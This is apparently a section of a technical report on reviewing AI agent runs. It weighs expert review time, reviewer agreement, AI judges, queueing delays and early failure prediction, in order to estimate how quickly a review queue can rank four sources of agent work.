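An expert judges a run by reading the task, following the agent's steps, checking the result and writing a verdict. The steps matter because a run can look finished and still be wrong. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording of a design task that called for a triangle. The person drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported the image as instructed. In another recording, someone completed a project update but posted it to the wrong channel. A reviewer who read only the update would miss that mistake.

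Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, analysed 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents. Most of the decisive errors were high-level mistakes, such as misreading the screen or stopping too early. These high-level mistakes produced no visible symptom for a median of 17 steps, and 60 percent became visible only at the final step.

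The total delay consists of the run, the wait for an expert, the reading, and the settling of any disagreement between experts. If the run takes a few hours and the reading an hour or two, most of a ten-day delay comes from waiting and settling disagreements.

### Hours of work per run

The shortest review times come from the narrowest review tasks. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists with over ten years' experience each spent about 20 minutes on a customer-service run and 30 on a data-science run. They checked only errors that AI judges had already flagged, so they didn't have to look for errors the judges had missed.

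In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science to find the cause of known failures in runs that averaged 156 steps. The students had AI-written summaries to help them navigate, and the task typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), three engineers with at least three years' experience compared two plans for evaluating an agent, each with its code. They took an average of 68 minutes per case. Their instructions allowed 15 to 20 minutes to study the agent and 20 to 30 minutes for each plan and its code. The task is more like judging a pair of research memos than following an agent's run.

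AgentHorizon's reviewers decided whether a recording met its instruction, the task closest to the one in the review queue. They spent 1.7 hours per recording on a first review, 1.2 hours on a second stage and 0.25 hours on classifying mistakes. The recordings averaged about 12 minutes, so reviewing took roughly 16 times as long as the recorded work. The vendor had estimated 1,960 hours for the whole project, including making the recordings, but it took 6,077 because calibrating the reviewers required extra passes.

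Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, compiled costs from older collections of agent runs, pricing human work at $20 an hour:

- **TRAIL:** One annotator spent an average of 35 minutes marking the errors in a run, and four more people checked the result for 20 minutes each. The total is 115 minutes, or about $38.
- **Who&When:** Three experts spent 84.3 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for 184 failures. That is 27.5 minutes per run for all three together, or $9.20.
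- **MAST:** An OpenAI model, o1, labelled the runs for an average of $1.80 each in fees. People also checked some of the labels, but their hours are unknown.

Specialists usually cost far more than $20 an hour. At $100, the TRAIL procedure would cost about $190 per run.

The next table applies these times to the 20 runs a day in the review queue, assuming each reviewer can read for six hours a day.

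| Type of review | Time per run | Expert-hours per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking flagged errors, as in Counsel | 30 minutes | 10 | 1.7 |
| Finding the cause of a failure, as in LongRCA Bench | 35 minutes | 12 | 1.9 |
| Comparing two written evaluations, as in Zhou and colleagues | 68 minutes | 23 | 3.8 |
| Marking errors with four checks, as in TRAIL | 115 minutes | 38 | 6.4 |
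| All the AgentHorizon review stages | 189 minutes | 63 | 10.5 |

These are all working times, but only calendar delay, the number of days between submitting a run and getting its verdict, matters for a bandit algorithm. Few studies report calendar delay, and it can be very different from working time. A TRAIL review takes less than two hours of work, but five people have to do it. If they worked one after another and each began on the next working day, the verdict would take a week.

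### How far experts agree

In LongRCA Bench, two or three people independently reviewed each of 294 failed runs. Pairs of reviewers blamed the same role, such as the planner or the coder, 66.1 percent of the time. They chose the same step as the origin of the failure 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Much of the disagreement was about which role was at fault. Pairs that blamed the same role chose the same step 59 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for pairs that blamed different roles.

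Always naming the most common role in each of the benchmark's five task collections would match about 40 percent of the final labels, so the figure for roles is less impressive than it looks. Agreement was even lower in an earlier calibration round with the same pool of reviewers, at 53.7 percent on the role and 24.7 percent on the step. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs it had reviewed.

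Other studies found much higher agreement. Hu and colleagues report agreement of up to 98.6 percent among ten graduate researchers, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Counsel's reviewers scored 0.78 on a similar measure, based on 15 runs. They chose from only three labels for each flagged error, whereas a LongRCA reviewer had to pick one step out of 156 in an average run.

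In Zhou and colleagues' study, engineers reached a kappa of 0.92 when they compared the evaluations on separate criteria such as code quality, but they disagreed about the overall winner in 8 of 40 cases.

These figures don't measure how often two experts would independently give the same pass-or-fail verdict on a long run. LongRCA Bench and the study by Hu and colleagues used only runs that had already failed. AgentHorizon did not measure independent agreement, but its records show how often a pass can be contested. Annotators made 850 recordings, each meant to satisfy an instruction. Review passed 388 without arbitration and another 135 after it. The team didn't use the other 327 as positive examples because it couldn't resolve reviewers' concerns. Similar disputes in the review queue would produce many late or censored verdicts.

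### What noisy verdicts do to the number of reviews

In the bandit model, the expert's verdict is the reward, so it is correct by definition. But suppose the team wants to know what a full panel would decide, and only one expert reads each run. If that expert disagrees with the panel with probability e, whichever verdict the panel would give, the observed gap between two sources is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of verdicts needed to detect the gap then grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

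The team can estimate this without a panel by giving some runs to two experts. If they agree on a share A of the runs and their errors are independent, then (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, and the number of verdicts grows by

1 / (2A − 1).

With about 250 error-free verdicts per source, the best source ranks first more than nine times in ten. The table shows how many noisy verdicts per source are needed to reach the same reliability.

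| Two experts agree | Error rate of each | Visible gap | Verdicts per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.100 | 250 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.089 | 313 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.077 | 417 |
| 70% | 18% | 0.063 | 625 |

At 80 percent agreement, an even split among the four sources would produce enough verdicts around day 93 instead of day 60. At 70 percent, it would take 2,500 runs, more than the whole project includes.

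An expert's time is usually better spent reviewing a new run than giving a second opinion on one already reviewed. When two experts agree on 80 percent of runs, giving every run a second reader reduces the variance of a source's estimated pass rate by 20 percent, while having the second expert read new runs reduces it by 50 percent, because runs from the same source differ more than two readings of one run do. Double reading makes more sense when runs cost much more than reviews. Neither approach corrects a bias that all the experts share, such as a preference for one source's writing style.

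### AI judges as early signals

AgentHorizon tested eleven models as judges of computer-use work. Its annotators recorded pairs of similar tasks, and swapping the two instructions in a pair gave recordings of competent work that didn't match the request. A judge therefore had to notice a small mismatch in a sequence of about 120 steps. The researchers put 528 items in a hard set because three other models had often misjudged them, and 683 in a simpler set. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid work accepted and the share of invalid work rejected, so guessing scores 50 percent.

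| Judge | Valid work accepted, hard set | Invalid work rejected, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, simpler set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, using tools to inspect the recording | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5, given the whole recording at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, using tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, using tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
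| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen worse on the hard set. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted only 10 percent of the invalid recordings, so it would suit a team that wanted to use accepted work without reading it. Qwen without tools rejected only 6 percent of the valid ones, so it would be better for discarding failures unread. AgentHorizon doesn't cover cases where real agents crash, stall or repeat themselves.

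A judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on the hard set would pass about 41 percent of runs from the best source in the review queue and 35 percent from the others. Because this gap is smaller, about 2.5 AI verdicts give as much information as one expert verdict. But GPT-5.5 cost only about $0.40 per recording, and the team wouldn't have to wait ten days for its verdicts. AI verdicts on the 200 runs made before the first expert verdict would give the team as much information as about 80 expert verdicts.

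This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every source. AgentHorizon's overall accuracy figures can't confirm that, and the AI judges of web agents described earlier missed far more good runs when the runs were long. So the team would still need expert verdicts on a random sample from each source.

An AI judge may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Counsel's reviewers checked 1,131 errors flagged by AI judges. About half had the correct location and explanation, a quarter had the right location but a poor explanation, and a quarter weren't errors. The best judge got the location right 88 percent of the time and the reasoning right 65 percent of the time. These figures don't cover errors the judges missed.

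High agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The AI judge in Zhou and colleagues' study picked the same overall winner as the majority of engineers in 39 of 40 cases. On the separate criteria, it matched them 75 percent of the time. But the engineers preferred the same system in about 80 percent of those comparisons, so always choosing that system would have matched them slightly more often.

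Judging research is harder still. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and had them choose between the two in each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, chance can easily shift a score by five points. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so newer models are not necessarily better judges of research.

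If errors were equally likely in both directions, about 25 verdicts from an AI judge that is right 60 percent of the time would provide as much information as one error-free verdict. A person who is right 77 percent of the time would need about 3.4. An AI judge with 60 percent accuracy would therefore do little to shorten the wait for expert verdicts on research memos.

### How delay grows near full capacity

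AI can also increase the amount of work waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reverted didn't rise. If a person still has to read every change, the reviewing work doubles too.

What this does to delay depends on how busy the reviewers already are. Suppose ten specialists review runs in the queue, each in a different field. Each can finish an average of 2.1 runs a day alongside other duties, so their total capacity is 21. If runs arrive at random and review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory gives the average delay in days as

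1 / (runs a specialist can finish per day − runs that arrive for that specialist per day).

Multiplying the average delay by the number of runs submitted per day gives the number of outstanding verdicts, a relationship known as Little's law.

| Runs submitted per day | Share of capacity used | Average delay | Outstanding verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.9 days | 9 |
| 15 | 71% | 1.7 days | 25 |
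| 18 | 86% | 3.3 days | 60 |
| 19 | 90% | 5 days | 95 |
| 20 | 95% | 10 days | 200 |
| 20.5 | 98% | 20 days | 410 |

At 20 runs a day, this gives the delay and the 200 outstanding verdicts assumed for the review queue. Submitting one fewer run a day would halve the delay. Doubling submissions from 10 to 20 runs a day would multiply the delay by 11, although the specialists could still keep up. If submissions doubled from 15 to 30 runs a day, they would exceed the specialists' capacity, and the backlog would grow by nine runs a day.

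These are long-run averages. A panel that started with no backlog would take months to reach the ten-day average, so early verdicts would come back sooner. Steadier submissions and more uniform review times would also shorten waits, but waits would still rise steeply as the panel neared full capacity.

Sharing the work would reduce delays far more than reading faster. If any of the ten experts could judge any run, the average delay at 20 runs a day would fall from ten days to about 1.3 days, because no run would wait for a busy expert while another expert was free. That may be possible for routine code, but probably not for research memos in ten different fields.

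The team could instead have experts review 15 of each day's 20 runs, chosen at random. The average delay would fall to 1.7 days, and the number of passes lost before the first verdicts would fall from 15 to about 2.5. But the team would have a quarter fewer verdicts to learn from for the rest of the project. Earlier proofs address how many runs a learner needs to follow.

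## Measurements of how early an agent's result can be predicted

The AI judges in the previous section read finished runs. If a team could predict the result while the agent was still working, it could stop a hopeless run early to save money. It might also use the prediction in place of the expert's verdict during the ten-day wait. Several 2026 studies measured how early such predictions become reliable. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies compare different sets of runs. The studies also test predictions of benchmark scores, which come from automatic tests or a known correct answer, and an expert might judge the same work differently.

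### Ending benchmark runs early

Developers may rerun a benchmark dozens of times while they adjust an agent, and a single pass can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, tried to save some of that money by ending runs once their results were predictable. They collected over 21,000 scored runs on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 software issues), TerminalBench (89 command-line tasks) and Toolathlon (108 tasks that involve a range of software tools). They then trained two classifiers on partial runs, one to recognise coming success and the other to recognise coming failure. For a new run, the stopping rule works like this:

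1. After each step, the program summarises the run so far in several hundred numbers. These cover what the agent has done, which errors and test results it has seen, and the wording of its actions. If the benchmark publishes a reference solution, they also cover how closely the agent's work matches it.
2. One classifier estimates the probability of success and the other the probability of failure. A correction fitted to past runs makes these estimates match observed frequencies more closely.
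3. If either estimate reaches its threshold, such as 0.95, the program stops the run and records the predicted result.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes another step. A run that never reaches a threshold finishes normally and gets its real score.

One 45-step run shows why early prediction can work. The agent had reproduced a bug by step 20 and fixed it at step 23 by changing a single line. It spent the remaining steps testing and didn't change the source code again. Anyone who could compare that line with the reference solution could have recorded a success at step 23.

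Shi and colleagues tested the classifiers on agents that were absent from the training data. On TerminalBench, they made the test harder by also removing from the training data every run that used the tested agent's model, or every run that used its scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

| Test | Agents | Steps saved | Correct predictions | Average change in agents' scores | Rank correlation with full runs |
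|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 26% | 95% | +0.8 points | 0.991 |
| TerminalBench, new model | 37 | 25% | 89% | −2.0 points | 0.959 |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 37 | 13% | 92% | −0.9 points | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 22 | 23% | 97% | −0.9 points | 0.994 |

Lower thresholds save more steps but make the scores less accurate. At 0.75, the rule saved 63 percent of the steps on SWE-bench Verified, but agents' scores were off by an average of 4.1 points.

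On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, the success classifier was too unreliable, so the rankings use only the failure classifier. Every classifier mistake then lowers an agent's score, and the loss varies between agents. Two TerminalBench agents that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost 4.6 and 1.2 points. That 3.4-point difference would be a third of the gap between sources in the review queue. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing versions during development, and full runs for published scores. The method also needs existing scored runs on the same benchmark, so it can't be used on a new benchmark.

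### Stated confidence on research tasks

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They ran five models on 646 questions from three research benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. At every step, the agent stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

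AUROC measures how well each signal ranked failures above successes, with 0.5 as chance. At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help, and the best way of summarising confidence over time raised the halfway figure only to 0.62.

Li and colleagues attribute this to agents abandoning one line of search for another. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, and its confidence fell from 70 to 65. Its confidence fell to 60 when it switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, and to 55 when it combined the clues. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its confidence rose to 85 and eventually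 to 95. Its confidence was lowest one step before it found the answer because the earlier scores were for searches it later abandoned.

On BrowseComp, the English-language web-search benchmark, 87 percent of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch in a run and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run.

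A comparison with TerminalBench gives some further support. Commands in TerminalBench change files, which makes starting again in another direction harder, and agents switched direction less often. For the three models that Li and colleagues tested on TerminalBench, the AUROC of stated confidence at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78.

Confidence was much too high throughout. It averaged 77 percent halfway through a run and 65 percent at the end, but only 31 percent of runs succeeded. AUROC doesn't detect this kind of overconfidence.

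### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, argue that predictors often seem good at spotting failing runs when they mostly know which tasks are hard. Their example uses two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a score of 0.9. Its AUROC comes from pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones:

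| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Correct, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Same task | Same task | 18 | 9 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The overall AUROC is therefore 0.90. Within each task it is exactly 0.50, because every attempt has the same score.

A pooled AUROC compares runs from all tasks and models together, while a within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model. The two are related by

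pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × all other comparisons,

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs have the same task and model. In the example w is 0.18. In a real collection with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, it was only 0.0007. If a predictor there went from chance to perfection within every task and changed in no other way, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured pooled and within-task AUROC on several public collections of repeated runs. On 80,036 runs by three Llama models, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run had a pooled AUROC of 0.69 but a within-task AUROC of only 0.54. The within-task AUROC rose to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the within-task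 AUROC stayed within 0.01 of chance through twenty turns. They give a within-task range of 0.50 to 0.55 for early monitors.

They also tested EarlyEval. Shi and colleagues had excluded each test agent from the training data but included the test tasks, so the classifiers could learn which tasks other agents had failed. On unseen tasks, the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when all attempts at a task still look identical. The within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

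The AUROC of 0.85 for final confidence compares runs across questions too, so some of it may come from recognising hard questions. The halfway figures have a different weakness, because a run's halfway point is known only after the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that placing checkpoints at a fraction of a run's final length raised one predictor's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63, because a checkpoint's position revealed how long the run would be.

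### Evidence for and against early signals within a task

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens (pieces of text), the within-task AUROC was about 0.50, although 88 percent of the remaining runs in the largest collection had already executed tests. The AUROC reached 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, when only 23 percent of the runs in that collection were still going. This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the two studies share an author and the collection of 67,074 runs.

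*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on two models, which averaged about 0.51 within tasks. They suggest that such early predictions may reflect task difficulty. Training an agent to predict its own results has a similar limit. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome. The agent learned to recognise at its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

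*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that successful and failed attempts at the same task can be told apart. It covers customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and includes only tasks that the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. After training on about 33 labelled attempts at a task, simple classifiers predicted the results of other attempts with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But these attempts were already finished, and a review team rarely has dozens of verdicts on the same task.

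Early prediction can also work if the cause of failure appears early. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents misleading search results in some runs. Features of the first step then predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. A review team could use a similar check for crashed tools or missing files.

Failures may become harder to predict as models improve. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC for its runs. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models also differ in ways other than capability, but a monitor tested on older agents could well do worse on newer ones.

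### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

Knowing how difficult tasks are is useful if the team can choose what to work on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 500 software tasks under a budget of two million tokens. Attempting the tasks in rotation solved 53 of them. A form of Thompson sampling that started with another model's success rates and favoured easy tasks that used few tokens solved 162, and a policy that was given every true success rate solved 173. Favouring such tasks suits a team that wants to solve as many as possible, but not one whose clients need particular tasks done.

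Adding a monitor that could stop runs didn't improve on this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of varying skill and found that stopping runs helped only once within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit at budgets of two to ten million. One likely reason is that a policy that already avoids hard tasks leaves few hopeless runs to stop.

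Srinivasan and colleagues compared continuing a run with abandoning it after 20,000 tokens and starting over under the same total budget. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 configurations. The new attempt has less budget left and has to repeat the early exploration.

Other studies nevertheless report savings from stopping runs early. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small model to predict a coding run's final result from its latest three steps. Compared with completing every run, using the model to stop runs cut the cost per solved task by 4.5 to 31 percent in three of four settings and made almost no difference in the fourth. The model's AUROC at the first check was about 0.64, but this was measured across tasks, so some of the savings may come from giving up on hard tasks that the team could have skipped before starting. Esfandyaridoulabi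 and colleagues use a stricter test because their comparison policy already avoids such tasks.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, saved 15 to 20 percent of tokens with a monitor that raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. They also found that restarts work better when the new attempt can use the code edits from the old one. With a looser alarm setting, these restarts raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, compared with 66.8 percent when restarting from nothing.

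On research tasks, Li and colleagues found it better to let the agent finish and to restart only if its final confidence was low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped.

Another reason to screen runs when they finish is that the experts are close to full capacity. In the earlier model of ten specialists, submitting 19 runs a day instead of 20 halves the average wait, so the team could hold back one run a day with low final confidence. In Li and colleagues' data, 95 percent of runs with a final confidence below 80 were failures. The team should still have experts review a random sample of the runs it holds back, because otherwise a source that states low confidence in good work would be at a permanent disadvantage.

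### What a bandit needs from a prediction

A bandit over sources needs each source's average prediction to match that source's pass rate, or at least the averages to rank the sources correctly. It doesn't need correct predictions of which individual runs will pass. Neither kind of AUROC directly measures the accuracy or ranking of these averages.

Suppose half the tasks in the review queue are easy and half are hard. The best source passes 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, while the others pass 80 percent and none. Their overall pass rates are then 0.5 and 0.4, as before. If the team splits the tasks evenly and at random, two simple predictors would do as follows:

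| What the predictor knows | Pooled AUROC | Predicted gap between best source and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the task is easy | 0.91 | 0 |
| Only each source's true pass rate | 0.54 | 0.10 |

The second predictor captures everything the bandit is trying to learn but looks almost useless, while the first looks excellent even though it can't distinguish the sources. Real data show a similar imbalance. In the 17-model collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got a pooled AUROC of 0.826 from each task's difficulty tier and subject area, and adding the model's identity raised it only to 0.845.

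Like using the machine-generated scores described earlier, accounting for task difficulty can still make each verdict more informative, but it doesn't make verdicts arrive sooner. In this example, each verdict would be as informative as about three verdicts used without task difficulty, provided the team knew the overall mix of tasks.

A prediction can replace a pending verdict only if it reflects differences between sources' work on the same tasks. EarlyEval's ranking of unseen agents is the closest measurement of this, but it uses real scores as well as predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, the rule stopped about 35 percent of runs, and the other 65 percent received their real scores. In the review queue, that 65 percent would still be waiting for an expert, so the rank correlation of 0.991 is little evidence of how well predictions alone would rank the four sources.

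When a prediction replaces the expert's verdict, it hardly matters whether it comes halfway through a run or at the end. If a run takes four hours, waiting for it to finish delays the prediction by two hours, whereas the verdict takes ten working days. The poor halfway results are therefore a problem for stopping runs early but not for replacing verdicts, where final confidence is the more promising signal.

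### Whether the link would hold for a new model

Final confidence can replace a verdict only if the same signal implies the same chance of a pass whichever source produced the run, as the earlier proofs assume. If every source's final confidence were 34 points too high, the average in Li and colleagues' data, the ranking of sources would still be right. But if the confidence of one of the weaker sources were 45 points too high and the others' 34, that source would appear one point better than the best one.

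A supplier can also change what a confidence score means. Hathidara's training reduced the average mismatch between stated confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12. If a supplier trained one source this way, the source's average confidence could fall sharply even if its work was as good as before, and a bandit that relied on the scores would choose it less often.

External monitors don't rely on the agent's own account, but their scores can also mean different things in different settings. Liang and colleagues set a threshold meant to stop at most 5 percent of successful runs. With the same model, that threshold stopped 1 percent of them on SWE-bench Verified and 28 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues trained a monitor on one model's runs, and it transferred to three other models, but they recalibrated its alarm threshold on validation data.

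In Gill and colleagues' tests, a predictor trained on one model's runs had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89 on that model and 0.76 to 0.83 on another. It still needed four successful and four failed attempts at each task. The predictor could therefore rank a new model's attempts at the same task, but a given score may not imply the same pass rate for both models.

Expert verdicts add further uncertainty, because a run can pass every test and still contain code that an expert would reject, and a research memo may have no known correct answer. Checking an early signal against expert verdicts on a new model's runs takes at least ten working days, so the signal can't safely replace expert review during the model's first two weeks.
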